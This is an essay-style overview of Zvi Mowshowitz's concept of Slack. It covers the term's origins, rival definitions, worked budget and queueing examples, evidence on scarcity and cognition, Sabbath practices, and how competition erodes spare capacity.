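# Slack: Zvi Mowshowitz's term for freedom from binding constraints

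## What Slack means, and how to tell whether you have it

Slack is the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. A person with Slack has the spare time, money, attention and social room to absorb a mistake, take an opportunity or turn down a bad deal. People who use the term this way usually capitalise it, and they apply it to overwork, household budgets, how organisations are run and the effects of competition.

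Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, introduced the term in a short blog post in September 2017. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning and decision-making that grew around the web forum LessWrong.

### From a parody religion to a blog post

Mowshowitz took the word from the Church of the SubGenius, a parody religion whose founders published its first pamphlet in Dallas in 1979. The Church's prophet is J. R. "Bob" Dobbs, supposedly a salesman from the 1950s, and in its literature a vast conspiracy cheats followers of their "Slack". The Church always capitalises the word and never concisely defines it. Followers seek Slack through sex and avoiding work, and expect it to bring a comfortable life without responsibility. Solomon Davidoff, a cultural studies scholar, described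 it as the ability to reach one's goals without effort. Carole Cusack, who studies religion, thought the Church's treatment of it resembled descriptions of the Tao.

Mowshowitz recommended *The Book of the SubGenius*, the 1983 scripture of the Church of the SubGenius, and advised taking it seriously but not literally. He kept the capital letter and the idea that outside forces try to take people's Slack, but dropped most of the rest. The Church uses Slack to mean freedom from work, whereas a hard-working person can have plenty of Slack in Mowshowitz's sense, and much of what he wanted it for takes effort.

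Mowshowitz found Slack hard to define precisely, but offered "the absence of binding constraints on behavior" as a close definition. LessWrong's *Slack* page, which indexes posts on the term, dates his original post to 30 September 2017 and reproduces its list of what Slack allows. Slack gives people a margin for error, so they can relax. It leaves room to explore, trade and play, and makes long-term planning possible. It prevents desperation, because someone who does not need today's offer can wait for a better one. It also lets people do things that may put them at a disadvantage: standing by friends, rewarding or punishing others as they deserve, keeping to a code, and describing things as they are without worrying how that looks.

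Mowshowitz did not spell out a mechanism, but most of these cases share one. The sacrifice or risk comes early, the benefit comes late or may never come, and a person already at the limit cannot take on the early part. For example, an employee with six months' savings can tell her manager that a project is failing, while a colleague who would miss the rent if he lost his job has to weigh that risk before speaking.

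As Mowshowitz said, a person with Slack can do some of these things and leave others alone, because nothing forces the choice. People with no margin at all do share their food and tell dangerous truths, so he overstated the case when he added that only with slack can one be "a righteous dude". It is easier to defend the claim that Slack helps people act well. He also didn't think Slack was always worth keeping. Someone about to lose their home, or working round the clock on a cure for a daughter's cancer, may be right to give it up, especially for a short time. He objected to people living that way when nothing extraordinary is happening.

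Mowshowitz called the post intentionally abstract and left out detailed justifications to keep it short. He referred readers who wanted a longer argument to *Scarcity*, a book about the effects of having too little. The post contains no data and relies on readers finding its claims about Slack's benefits plausible.

Mowshowitz also collected other uses of the word, most of which fit his definition. Slacks are trousers that do not bind. A slacker does not accept some limits that other people treat as fixed. In the West Indies, slackness means vugarity, and also a kind of dancehall music with sexual lyrics; the constraint that does not bind is politeness. The most useful of these senses comes from project management, where the slack in a task is the time it can slip without delaying later tasks or the end of the project. Suppose decorators cannot paint a room until the windows arrive, which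 takes five days, and the plaster dries, which takes three. The plaster has two days of slack, but the windows have none, so if they arrive a day late, the painting starts a day late. Slack in this sense can be measured, so it may be possible to measure it in other settings.

### Checking whether a limit binds

Optimisation theory, the mathematics of choosing the best option within given limits, has a standard quantity called slack. Mowshowitz did not name it as his source, but it helps to make his definition checkable. Write a person's choices as a list of amounts x, the quantity of some resource that one unit of each choice uses up as a list a, and the quantity available as b. The limit is then

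a·x ≤ b,

where a·x is the total used. The slack in the limit is what remains:

s = b − a·x.

If s is above zero, the limit does not bind. If s is zero, it does.

Suppose a woman earns 3,000 a month, spends 2,600 and has no savings. Her slack is 400. If a bill for 300 arrives, she can pay it without changing anything else about her month and still have 100 left. The bill uses up some of her slack, but her budget still does not bind. A bill for 500 would instead raise her planned spending to 3,100, so she would have to cut 100 from something else. Her spending would then be exactly 3,000, leaving her with no slack and a budget that binds.

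Mowshowitz wrote that a lack of Slack "compounds and traps", and the same example shows how on a small scale. Suppose she borrows the missing 100 instead of cutting back, and owes 120 the month after. She then starts that month with slack of 280, so she has to borrow again to pay a bill for 300, which she could easily have paid before. Savings of 200 at the start would have prevented both loans.

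Her free hours are slack in a separate limit, the one on her time, and they help with the bill only if she can sell them. At 20 an hour after tax, five hours of extra work would cover the missing 100. If her contract forbids a second job, or nobody wants to hire her for the hours she has, her 15 free hours don't help with the bill, and 50 wouldn't either. Neel Nanda, in *On Slack* (2020), treats time and money as exchangeable. A job turns hours into money, and he pays for a website builder instead of using a free alternative because it saves him time. How far a surplus of one resource makes up for a shortage of another depends on whether such exchanges are possible and on what terms.

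The subtraction can mislead when a choice is all-or-nothing. Suppose no bill arrives, but the woman would like to take a course that costs 500. She cannot afford it, so she does not enrol and ends the month with 400 unspent. By the formula, her budget has slack and does not bind, but it has changed what she does. The opposite error is also possible. A man who would spend exactly 3,000 a month however much he earned has zero slack on an income of 3,000, although the limit has not changed what he does. Mowshowitz's definition concerns behaviour, so the better test is whether she would act differently if the limit disappeared. The formula is a quick substitute that works well when people can adjust their spending a little at a time.

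The counterfactual question is also imperfect, because people do not always know what they would do. In *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things* (2022), Raemon recalls a winter when the team at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, took on many difficult projects at once. Raemon had thought of slack mainly as protection against the usual dangers of overload. LessWrong writer John Wentworth replied that he was most interested in the space it gives people to notice subtle things and think about them. If he is right, overloaded people asked what they would do with a free week may answer "nothing much" because they have not had time to form the thoughts that would have filled it.

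### Is it only freedom?

One early reader of the post thought Mowshowitz had found something new and useful but had described it too broadly, because "the absence of binding constraints on behavior" sounded like a synonym for freedom. The reader suggested starting from a resource, such as time, energy, money or social standing. Slack would then mean keeping some of that resource spare for when a good use turns up.

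This version is easy to apply, and it came with the explanation that people run out of slack because they underestimate what a resource will be worth to them later. A gambler spends cash that would matter far more if he lost his job. Someone who likes to be agreeable says yes to one project after another and discovers too late how tiring they are. Mowshowitz at first thought "freedom provided by having spare resources" was a decent second attempt, though he hoped for something better, but he rejected it on reflection.

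The woman with the bill gives one reason to agree with him. She has 15 spare hours a week, but if she cannot sell them, she has no room to deal with the 500. A reserve that nobody uses may be closer to clutter than to Slack. Another reader pointed out that people can also have room to act without a reserve. Toyota is famous for cutting its stocks of spare parts, yet as this reader remembered it, anyone on the company's assembly line could pull a cord to stop production, which gave workers a great deal of room to act.

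Another proposal defines slack by how quickly results worsen as a person moves away from the best action. The available actions can be thought of as points on a map, with similar actions close together and the height of the ground representing the value of each result. A person has plenty of slack if the best region is a plateau, where a small slip loses little value, and hardly any if it is a sharp peak. Near the best action, a slip of size d loses roughly ½kd² in value, where k measures how sharply the ground falls away. Someone who can bear a loss of at most L can therefore tolerate slips of up to about √(2L/k). If k is a hundred times larger, the largest tolerable slip is ten times smaller.

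This definition explains margin for error very well, and it agrees with the budget example. If the woman is spending 2,600 and miscounts by 50, she is 50 poorer, but if she is spending 3,000, the same mistake may mean a missed rent payment. Flatness alone is not enough, though, because a prisoner whose every choice leads to the same bad day has it too. The reader who proposed the definition spoke of small changes that do not knock a person out of a "win", which excludes the prisoner, but then the definition needs a separate account of what counts as winning. It also explains little about exploration, where the point of having slack is to try actions very different from the current best one and see what happens.

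Other people have called Slack the distance to one's constraints, spare capacity, or room to manoeuvre. The fullest defence of Mowshowitz's own wording is a later writer's 14,000-word article in a philosophy journal, which the writer then condensed for LessWrong. The article also carries the names of two people, identified in the condensed version as ZM and SS, to credit them with the core ideas, though they don't necessarily endorse every refinement.

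Slack is freedom from binding constraints, and a constraint is binding only if it rules out options that matter to the decision. In the old quip, the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law applies to the rich, but it does not affect them, since they were going to sleep at home anyway.

Philosophers commonly distinguish three kinds of freedom, and the writer compares Slack with each:

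- **Negative freedom** is the absence of constraints. Lock the door of a room and the person inside is unfree to leave, even if she meant to stay and never learns about the lock.
- **Positive freedom** also requires certain inner capacities, so that an addict with a truly irresistible craving is not free to abstain, though nobody is stopping him.
- **Republican freedom** is the absence of domination. A slave whose master never interferes still lacks it, because the master could start tomorrow.

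Slack differs from all of them, on this account, because removing a constraint is only one way to escape its effects. The woman's creditor might cancel the bill. She might have enough savings that the bill doesn't matter, or she might find evening work to pay it. The writer calls these removing a constraint, gaining a buffer and gaining an option, and admits that the last two overlap, since money buys options and options bring in money. The emphasis also differs, because talk of freedom is mostly about limits that other people impose, whereas Slack covers limits of every kind, including those a person takes on willingly. A father who has promised to attend his daughter's recital has less Slack that evening, but nobody would call him politically unfree.

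The part about options is open to challenge. Many people would say that a woman who gains the chance to sell her labour has become freer, in which case options count towards freedom as well as Slack. The distinction between ruling out an option and affecting a decision is easier to defend, and it is enough to answer the original complaint. The locked door reduces the negative freedom of someone who meant to stay in the room, but it reduces her Slack little or not at all.

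One objection to that answer is that if only the limits that affect decisions count, people can gain Slack by wanting less. The woman who talks herself out of the 500 course has one fewer binding constraint but no more money. A defender of the definition can partly answer this by saying that "affecting" can include probabilities. A constraint may count because it makes some action much less likely. For instance, it may make the action impossible if a second, quite probable constraint arrives, and it counts even if the second never does. Giving up the course then gains her little if she will probably want it again by spring. On this reading, the 300 bill did reduce her Slack. She paid it without changing her plans, but it left her with 100 for whatever came next.

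### How an absence can have a size

If Slack is an absence, it can seem puzzling that one person has more of it than another, since absence doesn't seem to come in degrees. The same writer compares Slack to a hole, which consists of nothing but still has a size. That size depends on how the surrounding material is arranged as well as on how much there is. Slack is likewise the space that constraints leave between them, so a person with many constraints may have plenty of Slack, while a person with few may have almost no Slack if one of them is very tight.

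The optimisation formula makes this more exact. Suppose the woman considers a commitment that costs 200 a month and takes 20 hours a week. She has enough money for two such commitments (400 ÷ 200 = 2) but enough time for only three quarters of one (15 ÷ 20 = 0.75). The smaller ratio determines how much she can take on. If she could not use money to free up time, a pay rise of 1,000 would not help, but five more free hours a week would make the whole commitment possible. More resources therefore give her more Slack only if they ease the tightest limit for the purpose at hand.

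Lifting a constraint can even reduce Slack, if it allows a kind of competition that people then have to join. For example, if a new law lets shops open on Sundays, a shopkeeper may soon have to open hers because her rivals do.

How much Slack a person has depends on what they need it for. To find out, they can pick a few demands that might plausibly arise, such as a broken boiler, a week with a sick child, or a job offer with a short deadline, and check separately whether they have the money, time and energy for each. *On Slack* includes similar everyday signs, such as savings that can absorb an unexpected expense. A household may easily afford a boiler repair but lack the time or energy to care for a sick child for a week, and more savings will not necessarily fix that.

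### The term since 2017

By April 2025 the LessWrong tag had 40 posts, of which Mowshowitz's original had the highest score. According to LessWrong, the capital letter distinguishes the term from ordinary English. The site also refers readers to a related sequence, "Slack and the Sabbath", named after the idea of a regular day of rest. The tagged posts cover subjects as varied as burnout among effective altruists, queueing theory, hobbies, negotiating with oneself and a way to make the travel site Booking.com less manipulative. Scott Alexander's "Studies on Slack" (2020) discusses competing systems, and *Slack in cells, slack in brains* extends the word to the free volume inside living cells.

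## How to keep slack in a life, a household or a team

Keeping slack means turning down paid work, interesting projects or pleasant evenings to leave room for problems that may never come. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to run short. Mowshowitz left the full case to *Scarcity: Why Having Too Little Means So Much* (2013). According to Harvard Magazine's *The Science of Scarcity*, the behavioural economist Sendhil Mullainathan joined Eldar Shafir, a Princeton psychologist, in 2008 to write it. They argue that a shortage of money or time leaves people less attention for everything else. If they are right, shortage makes itself worse, because people make their worst decisions when mistakes do the most harm.

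### Does running short make people think less clearly?

In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) asked 101 shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine money problems, such as a car that needed repairs. Some shoppers read that the repair would cost $150, others $1,500. While they considered what to do, they took a test of reaction control and Raven's matrices, a common part of IQ tests in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Richer and poorer shoppers scored about the same when the repair was cheap, but the poorer shoppers did much worse when it was expensive, while the richer ones did about as well in both cases.

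The gap did not appear when the same numbers were used in stories unrelated to money, so a fear of large numbers cannot explain it. It persisted when the researchers paid 25 cents for each correct answer. They estimated the effect at about 13 IQ points, comparable to losing a night's sleep. That is a large effect for an imaginary car repair, and each combination of income and repair cost included only about 25 people.

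The same team's field study is more convincing because the shortage was real. Sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, get most of their income once a year, at harvest. The researchers tested 464 of them before and after harvest. In the fortnight before the first test, 78% had pawned belongings, compared with 4% in the fortnight before the second. The farmers solved 4.35 of ten Raven's items when poor and 5.45 when richer. Mills stagger the harvest over several months, which let the researchers separate the effect of the harvest from that of the season. The gap also appeared among 316 farmers who had already cut their cane but were still waiting for the money, so neither hard labour nor worry about the crop explains it.

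Later attempts to replicate this kind of research went badly. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 scarcity studies online, each with 2.5 times the original sample. The studies came from papers citing a 2012 article by Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir on scarcity and borrowing. Only four replications gave a significant result. Three of them made people feel short of money and then asked them to make a financial or consumer decision, and the fourth concerned physical pain. In these studies, prompting people to think about scarcity had little effect on cognitive ability.

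In their *Correction for O'Donnell et al.* (2022), the team withdrew one of the unsuccessful replications, whose materials had differed from the original study's, and acknowledged that only 18 of the 20 original effects had been significant. Shah, Mullainathan, Shafir and a colleague had also found errors in the analysis of two of their own studies. Fixing the errors left both effects small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They objected to the whole audit in a letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). The audit did not repeat the farm study, though, and it could provide little evidence about people living through a real shortage.

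In a newer experiment in rural China, *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, prompting people to think about urgent financial needs lowered scores on a 12-item Raven's test from 61.5% to 54.6% in Yunnan but made no meaningful difference in Shaanxi. The effect didn't depend on income or time since people's last payment in either province, though one might expect it to if real hardship were the cause. In *The Psychology of Poverty*, Haushofer and Salicath (2023) reviewed the research on scarcity, stress and decision-making and judged the evidence "relatively weak".

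So money worries probably do affect decisions about money, and the farm study is a serious reason to think that real poverty impairs thinking more widely, but the 13-point figure isn't reliable. Much of Mowshowitz's claim that a lack of Slack traps people doesn't depend on psychology. The woman in the earlier example who borrowed 100 and owed 120 a month later would have been in trouble however clearly she thought.

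### Worth It

Mowshowitz's first piece of advice is to ask whether a thing is "Worth It" before buying it. Being unable to afford something is a good reason not to buy it, but being able to afford it is no reason to buy it. He said the phrase "You can afford it" made him angrier than almost any other.

The same woman has 400 left each month after her usual spending. If she takes out two subscriptions at 50 each, she has 300 left and can still pay a surprise bill for 300. She can afford a third subscription too, but it leaves her with 250, and she would have to cut something or borrow to pay the bill. Suppose such a bill arrives one month in ten and falling short costs her 60 in fees and interest. The third subscription then costs her 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 56 a month on average. That is only slightly more than its price, so she should buy it if she loves it. If falling short would instead mean losing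 her flat, a loss she values at 6,000, the average cost is 650 a month. How carefully she should protect the last of her margin therefore depends mostly on what happens when it runs out.

Few people do this calculation every time someone asks for an hour of their time. Nanda describes a "naive optimiser" in his head that tells him to fill free time with another course or commitment. Each choice seems sensible at the time, but together they use up all his slack. He doesn't trust himself to resist case by case, so he keeps Sunday afternoons clear for whatever he feels like doing. By his count, something really good comes of it one time in two or three.

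Mowshowitz also recommended checking regularly that reserves are not running low. Their total can be misleading because, as one of Raemon's readers pointed out, a busy person's free time tends to come in small, scattered pieces. Ten free hours in half-hour gaps won't cover an afternoon at the hospital unless the person can move other commitments.

### A day with fixed rules

Mowshowitz and another rationalist blogger, Ben Hoffman, both tried to solve the problem of constant small decisions by keeping a weekly Sabbath. In *Sabbath hard and go home*, Hoffman describes a solo camping trip on which he left his phone off because he had forgotten a spare battery. He could soon think about parts of his life that had overwhelmed him the day before, and he wished he had done it years earlier. He realised that a Sabbath would have given him the chance within seven days. Hoffman defines leisure as time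 when a person isn't responding to a stream of demands, whether from a boss or a newsfeed.

Mowshowitz had made much the same discovery on his own camping trip, and he wrote a set of rules. He lights candles before sundown on Friday and another candle after sundown on Saturday. In between, he does no work, spends no money, lights no fires and takes in nothing from the outside world except in person. He also makes no decisions that affect the following week. For leisure, he may do what he chose in advance or feels a spontaneous urge to do, but he may not browse.

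The rules are strict because someone who asks each Saturday what would be most restful may well decide on a short drive or one phone call, and soon the whole day is open to negotiation. A fixed deadline on Friday also forces people to find time for chores during the week instead of letting them spill into Saturday. Mowshowitz therefore waits until Sunday to revise a rule.

Hoffman values the Sabbath rules partly because they are hard to keep when life is going badly. A person may be unable to prepare a day ahead, afford a day without work, or get through a day without broadcast entertainment. Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath to save a life, but Hoffman argues that anyone who has to break it every week may be living in a permanent emergency. Mowshowitz adds that the warning comes early, since a person who gives up the ritual dinner still has other reserves left.

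The alarm can also be false. A nurse with Saturday shifts may be doing fine, as may someone who chose a cheap house a long drive from their friends. A fixed day of rest can also become another list of duties. One of Hoffman's readers, Jason Green-Lowe, estimated that the schedule of prayers, meals and songs on an Orthodox Sabbath leaves about two hours of free time out of 24. Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), in *Sabbath Commentary*, agreed that protecting Slack by taking some away is "weird" and "also suspicious". His childhood Sabbaths had mostly been rules against having fun. He now makes exceptions for writing and for football games picked in advance, and he doesn't think everyone needs a Sabbath. The evidence for the practice is a few people's experience over a few months, so the sensible way to find out whether it helps is to try it for a month.

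### Three surprises a week

In *My slack budget*, Raemon suggests a more measurable target of having enough slack to absorb three surprise problems in a week without drawing on reserves. A surprise may be a medical bill, a friend in distress or an illness that requires several calls to doctors. He defines reserves as whatever does not replenish within the week. He can stay up late once to finish an assignment and still do his job the next day, but a week of late nights would make him worse at it.

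Raemon chose three because he has a week with that many surprises at least a couple of times a year, and he wrote the post after a week with four. A rough calculation supports his choice. If surprises arrived independently and he had exactly two weeks a year with three or more, he would average about 0.74 surprises a week. With room for only one, he would be overwhelmed in about nine weeks of the year, and with room for two, in two weeks. With room for three, he would be overwhelmed about once every three years. Real problems are more likely to arrive together, since an illness can bring both bills and missed deadlines, so it would probably happen more often than that.

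He also warns against taking on tasks that will probably be fine. If each has a 10% chance of growing into something much bigger, he says, one in ten will go wrong. That is right on average, and the chance that at least one of ten such tasks goes wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

One reader, Anna T, liked the rule but said she never met it and would never do anything meaningful if she tried. Raemon took the objection seriously enough to consider rewriting the end of the post. Another reader suggested filling the spare time with projects that are easy to drop, which recovers some of the time's value in quiet weeks. In a later review, Raemon was still confident that people should be able to absorb some surprises, but much less sure that three was the right number. He had just spent a year at the edge of his own budget, and recovering had taken several months and required him to give up some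 important things. A friend had helped by reminding him of his own rule.

A surprise budget still leaves out the benefit that interested John Wentworth most, the room to notice subtle things. Raemon divides what people do into deliberate work, rest and a looser kind of reflection in which new ideas turn up. People who skip rest eventually get too tired to go on, but people who skip reflection don't notice the ideas they miss. One manager realised only while on holiday that a job he had been trying to fill for months should be a different job. If people can't tell when they are missing out on reflection, they have to set time aside for it before they feel the need.

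### Testing the 60% rule

In a popular comment under Mowshowitz's original post, a reader wrote that computer systems made of many connected parts get the most work done at just over 60% of their maximum load, because above that the parts spend too long waiting for one another. The reader extended the rule to assembly lines and to people.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, supports part of this. In the simplest standard model, jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length and wait for one worker. If the average job takes time S and the worker is busy for a fraction ρ of the time (the utilisation), the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is

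W = S / (1 − ρ).

For jobs that take an hour on average, this gives:

| Utilisation | Average time to completion | Jobs finished in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 hours | 6 |
| 80% | 5 hours | 8 |
| 90% | 10 hours | 9 |
| 95% | 20 hours | 9.5 |

Delay grows steeply, and going from 90% to 95% doubles it. But the amount of finished work keeps rising too, so 60% does not maximise it. What the worker should aim for depends on how much delay matters. Suppose a finished job is worth v and every hour that a job spends waiting or in progress costs c. With one-hour jobs, the average number of unfinished jobs is ρ/(1 − ρ), so the net gain per hour is

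vρ − cρ/(1 − ρ),

which is highest at

ρ = 1 − √(c/v).

The best load is therefore 60% when an hour's delay reduces a job's value by 16%. It rises to 90% if the loss is 1%, as it might be for routine paperwork, and falls to about 29% if the loss is half, as it might be for an ambulance crew.

Predictable work allows a fuller schedule. If every job takes exactly an hour but arrivals are still random, the average wait before a job starts is half as long, so at 90% utilisation the average job is finished after 5.5 hours instead of 10. The commenter would be right about throughput in a system where overload wastes effort, for example because people keep switching between tasks or have to redo rushed work. The utilisation at which output peaks depends on how much effort the system wastes, and there is no reason to expect it to be 60% everywhere.

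The commenter also argued that people get tired: a person can walk 20 miles slowly but tires after running five fast. That is a good reason to pace oneself, but it is separate from the argument about queues, and hardly anyone knows what 100% of their capacity is. One reader who had lived at roughly 60% for a year found it generally good, though he had cut back on learning new skills. He had also run a winter event at what felt like 105%, and thought the extra effort made it better. As a rule of thumb, 60% is a reasonable place to start for someone whose work arrives unpredictably and can't wait.

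### Too much slack, and other people's

Some readers of the original post thought they had too much slack. One often wasted his free weekends and talked himself out of any regular commitment because it would reduce his slack. He felt most alive in sailing races, where going as fast as was safe took all his attention. He concluded that a person might keep most constraints loose and choose one or two to push against. Nanda had written that most lives lack slack by default, but after hearing from people who thought they had too much, he admitted he had generalised from his own circle. He added that watching hours of television doesn't prove that somebody has slack, since people who feel permanently behind also procrastinate.

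Choosing a demanding commitment is compatible with Mowshowitz's idea, because Slack makes the choice possible. The sailor's weekends are harder to defend, and they fit "Slack Club", a criticism of the rationalist community. According to the critic, the community attracts clever but lazy people who prefer ingenious shortcuts to hard work and like to keep their options open, which makes them bad at achieving anything together, and the idea of slack lets them feel good about these habits. One reader replied that people need slack to keep the commitments they want to make, and suspected that the critic was using the word in the Church of the SubGenius's sense. The critic didn't compare the community with other groups, and another reader had found that few community groups of any kind get much done. Still, the sailor had used slack as a reason to refuse every regular commitment, which is the habit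 the critic complained about.

Julia Wise, who tried a Sabbath of this kind while raising two small children, made a more practical objection in a reply to Mowshowitz. When one parent gets more slack, she wrote, the other usually gets less, because most childcare continues when the screens go off. The Friday dinner also takes work, which gets little attention in the posts. A relative of hers had worked at a Jewish school that closed at lunchtime on Fridays so that the female staff could go home and cook. If one parent takes all of Saturday off, the other has to do that day's work alone. Swapping on Sunday gives each of them a proper rest, but the household gains slack overall only if it gets outside help or drops some of the work.

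Wentworth, in *Slack Has Positive Externalities For Groups*, argues that one person's slack mostly benefits other people. When a group is looking for a meeting time, a member with an open calendar lets everyone else keep their busy schedules. Since that member gets only a small share of the benefit, Wentworth expects people to keep less slack than would be best for the group. He and Wise describe different cases. A parent who gets a free day by leaving the children with the other parent has only moved slack between them, whereas a parent who turns down an optional project has created slack that both can use when a child is ill.

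Wentworth suggests that groups reward members who keep slack, or require it, as the US National Guard does when it expects members to leave their other commitments in an emergency. He also suggests that people might avoid those who have very little slack. That would make a team more flexible, but it would tend to exclude parents of small children and people short of money, who often have little choice about how much slack they have.

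Sharing a buffer is a kinder option, and Wentworth's own mathematics supports it. When independent workloads are combined, their ups and downs partly cancel, so the variation in the total grows only with the square root of their number. Four colleagues who each need five spare hours a week to handle surprises on their own need 20 in total. If they can do one another's work, a shared buffer of about 5 × √4 = 10 hours gives similar protection. The saving disappears if their bad weeks coincide. Parents can't count on saving much, because they often both catch a child's stomach bug in the same week.

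## How to recognise competition that uses up slack

People who guard their slack can still lose it when a rival gives up theirs. A freelancer who keeps her weekends free may lose clients to one who answers emails on Sundays, and then have to choose between her weekends and her income. Rationalists call this kind of competition Moloch.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) used the figure of Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to explain how a system can survive when everyone in it hates it. Suppose people are competing for something, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value. Those who make the sacrifice do better, so the rest must copy them or lose. Once everyone has done so, their relative positions are the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed.

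One of Alexander's 14 examples is the competition for houses near good schools. If some families take a second job to outbid the others, the rest have to do the same, and the extra income goes to whoever owns the houses. The families could have the same houses on one income if they all agreed to stop, but a family that stops alone is outbid. They have mostly given up slack, in the form of time at home and financial security.

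Alexander gave four reasons why such races haven't yet taken everything. First, when resources are plentiful, people can make time for art and long lunches without being driven out by those who do nothing but compete, just as sea-floor creatures feast for a while when a dead whale sinks. Second, bodies have limits, so overworking people eventually stops producing more. Third, businesses and politicians compete partly by giving customers and voters what they want. Fourth, people can coordinate through laws, guilds, customs or friendships. Alexander trusted only coordination in the long run, because he expected technology to erode the other three.

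### Two bakeries

Suppose a town buys 200 loaves a day from its two bakeries. A loaf sells for 10 and costs 9 to make, including wages, and both bakeries spend the difference on extra staff so that everyone can take longer breaks. The smaller bakery sells 60 loaves a day, so it has 60 to spend on extra staff. The larger one sells 140.

If the smaller bakery cuts its price to 9.50 and all the customers switch, it makes 200 × 0.50 = 100. The larger bakery now sells nothing, so it matches the price and wins its customers back. Sales return to 60 and 140, but the bakeries have only 30 and 70 a day to spend on breaks. The smaller one has the same reason to cut again, to 9.25, and the cuts continue until the price reaches 9. Both bakeries then sell as much bread as they did at the start, but they can no longer pay for the longer breaks.

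The money the bakeries lost has gone to their customers, who now save 200 a day between them. As one of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out, every transaction has a buyer as well as a seller, so a race that ruins the sellers may be very good for the buyers. If the bakeries agreed to hold the price at 10, they would keep their breaks, but they would be running a small cartel. It therefore helps to ask who receives what the competitors give up. Here it is the customers, but in an arms race it may be nobody, since both countries pay for missiles and neither is safer.

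### When other people can see the slack

Mowshowitz's 2017 post on Slack is mostly about other ways of losing it. He wrote that many things are Out to Get You, meaning designed to take as much of your time, attention or money as they can. Some take only a limited amount, and he called these compact. A cinema ticket is compact because its price is fixed and the film ends. Compact things use up slack only if a person takes on too many of them. Others take more and more until there is no slack left. Checking Facebook in every spare minute is one example, and giving to a good cause can be another, if a donor starts to think of every dollar as a fraction of a life saved. The cause has no natural stopping point, so the donor has to set a limit beforehand.

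People also tell each other "You can afford it", and this works like a tax. The woman from the earlier examples has 400 left at the end of the month. A relative finds out and asks for half, which leaves her with 200. A friend then asks for half of that, and a neighbour asks for half of what remains, so she ends up with 50. Each person asked for only half of what she had left, but together they took 87.5% of the original 400. Mowshowitz warned that this tax soon approaches 100% if nobody resists it.

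People avoid a tax on slack much as they avoid other taxes, by hiding what they have or using it up quickly. Where anyone with free time gets extra work, everyone learns to look busy. One reader noticed something similar with mobile phones, which at first let people leave the house while they waited for an important call. Then other people began to expect them to be available all the time. Another reader blamed managers rather than phones, and recommended telling them no, with a union's help if necessary.

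Mowshowitz thought it was worse when people treat slack as a kind of disloyalty. His example is Maya Millennial, a character from an essay by Venkatesh Rao, who is trying to look like she's on the way to success. She posts everything to Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram, spends all her spare cash on her image, and is careful about what she says and whom she sees. She can't let anyone see her have a free evening, because it would suggest that she wasn't dedicated enough.

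Maya and the bakers lose their slack in different ways. The bakeries cut breaks because breaks cost money. If one of them found a cheaper way to bake, it could match its rival's price and keep the breaks. Maya gives up her evenings because other people take the sacrifice as a sign of commitment. If an app wrote all her posts for her, she would have to prove her commitment some other way, because posting would no longer require a sacrifice.

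Imagining that the slack is secret helps show which mechanism is at work. A secret break would still cost the bakery money, but a secret free evening would hurt Maya only if someone found out. She might also escape the problem by moving to a workplace or a group of friends where nobody keeps track of her evenings, while the bakery would have the same trouble in any town with a cheaper rival.

It isn't clear how many people are in Maya's position. Mowshowitz thought it was more common than people realise, but gave no figures, and one reader didn't know anyone like her. In the discussion, Mowshowitz guessed that most people in her position were making a mistake and should probably quit. He also mentioned student loans, health insurance and childcare, which can leave people without slack even if they don't care about their image.

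Two readers connected the post with Alexander's essay. One thought using up slack was about 75% of what Moloch does. The other defined slack as any resource a person could sacrifice for a competitive advantage. That definition fits the bakers' breaks very well, but savings less well. A bakery with enough cash to replace a broken oven has slack in Mowshowitz's sense, but if it uses the cash to lower its prices, it may go out of business the first time the oven fails.

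### Why there is any slack left

In *Immoral Mazes*, a sequence of 17 posts from 2019 and 2020, Mowshowitz asked why anyone still has slack if competition works like this. An early post, *Moloch Hasn't Won*, goes through Alexander's examples and argues that hardly any have turned out as badly as the theory predicts, though it more or less concedes the US Congress. Many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, most countries' military budgets are a modest share of their economies, and people caught in poverty traps usually have lives outside work. The next post, *Perfect Competition*, concludes that competition must be imperfect, because perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what people compete on, and plenty of value remains.

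Economists call competition perfect when there are many buyers and sellers, the products are identical, everyone knows all the prices, and firms can enter or leave the market freely. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit. A firm that charges more sells nothing, and a firm that pays for anything its customers don't care about loses money. Real markets rarely come close to this. Mowshowitz's main example of imperfect competition is farmers' markets, which were also the top result when he searched for an example of perfect competition.

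Competition only has to be slightly imperfect for the breaks to survive. Suppose 80 of the larger bakery's 140 customers like its bread or its staff enough to keep paying 10 when the smaller bakery cuts its price to 9.50. The larger bakery makes 80 if it keeps its price and only 70 if it matches the cut. The smaller one gains 60 customers but makes 120 × 0.50 = 60, the same as before, so it has no reason to start the price war.

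The customers might stay because of habit or kindness. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the original essay, argues that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that things look much better if they are only 95% selfish. The bakery example supports this if the customers are a little unselfish. Unselfish owners would help less, since a generous bakery still closes if all its customers leave.

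The first step of Mowshowitz's argument, that producers have no slack, is convincing for a firm setting its prices but much less so for the people who work there. One reader objected that perfect competition removes only economic profit, which is whatever a business earns beyond what its owners could get elsewhere. At a price of 9, the bakers still receive their wages, and if bakers are scarce, those wages may be high enough to leave them with savings and free evenings. Wages fall to bare subsistence only if there are far more workers than jobs, and readers pointed out that for two centuries richer people have generally had fewer children, not more. Mowshowitz replied that he was describing a whole world of perfect competition, which never changes and in which the consumers are also the producers. He later wrote that he stood by what he had written but would look for a completely different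 approach if he did it again.

A simpler explanation for much of what survives, offered by another reader, is that customers want good things and companies that don't provide them lose to companies that do. Alexander had said something similar. This explains well why people can buy decent bread, but not why the bakers would have any slack.

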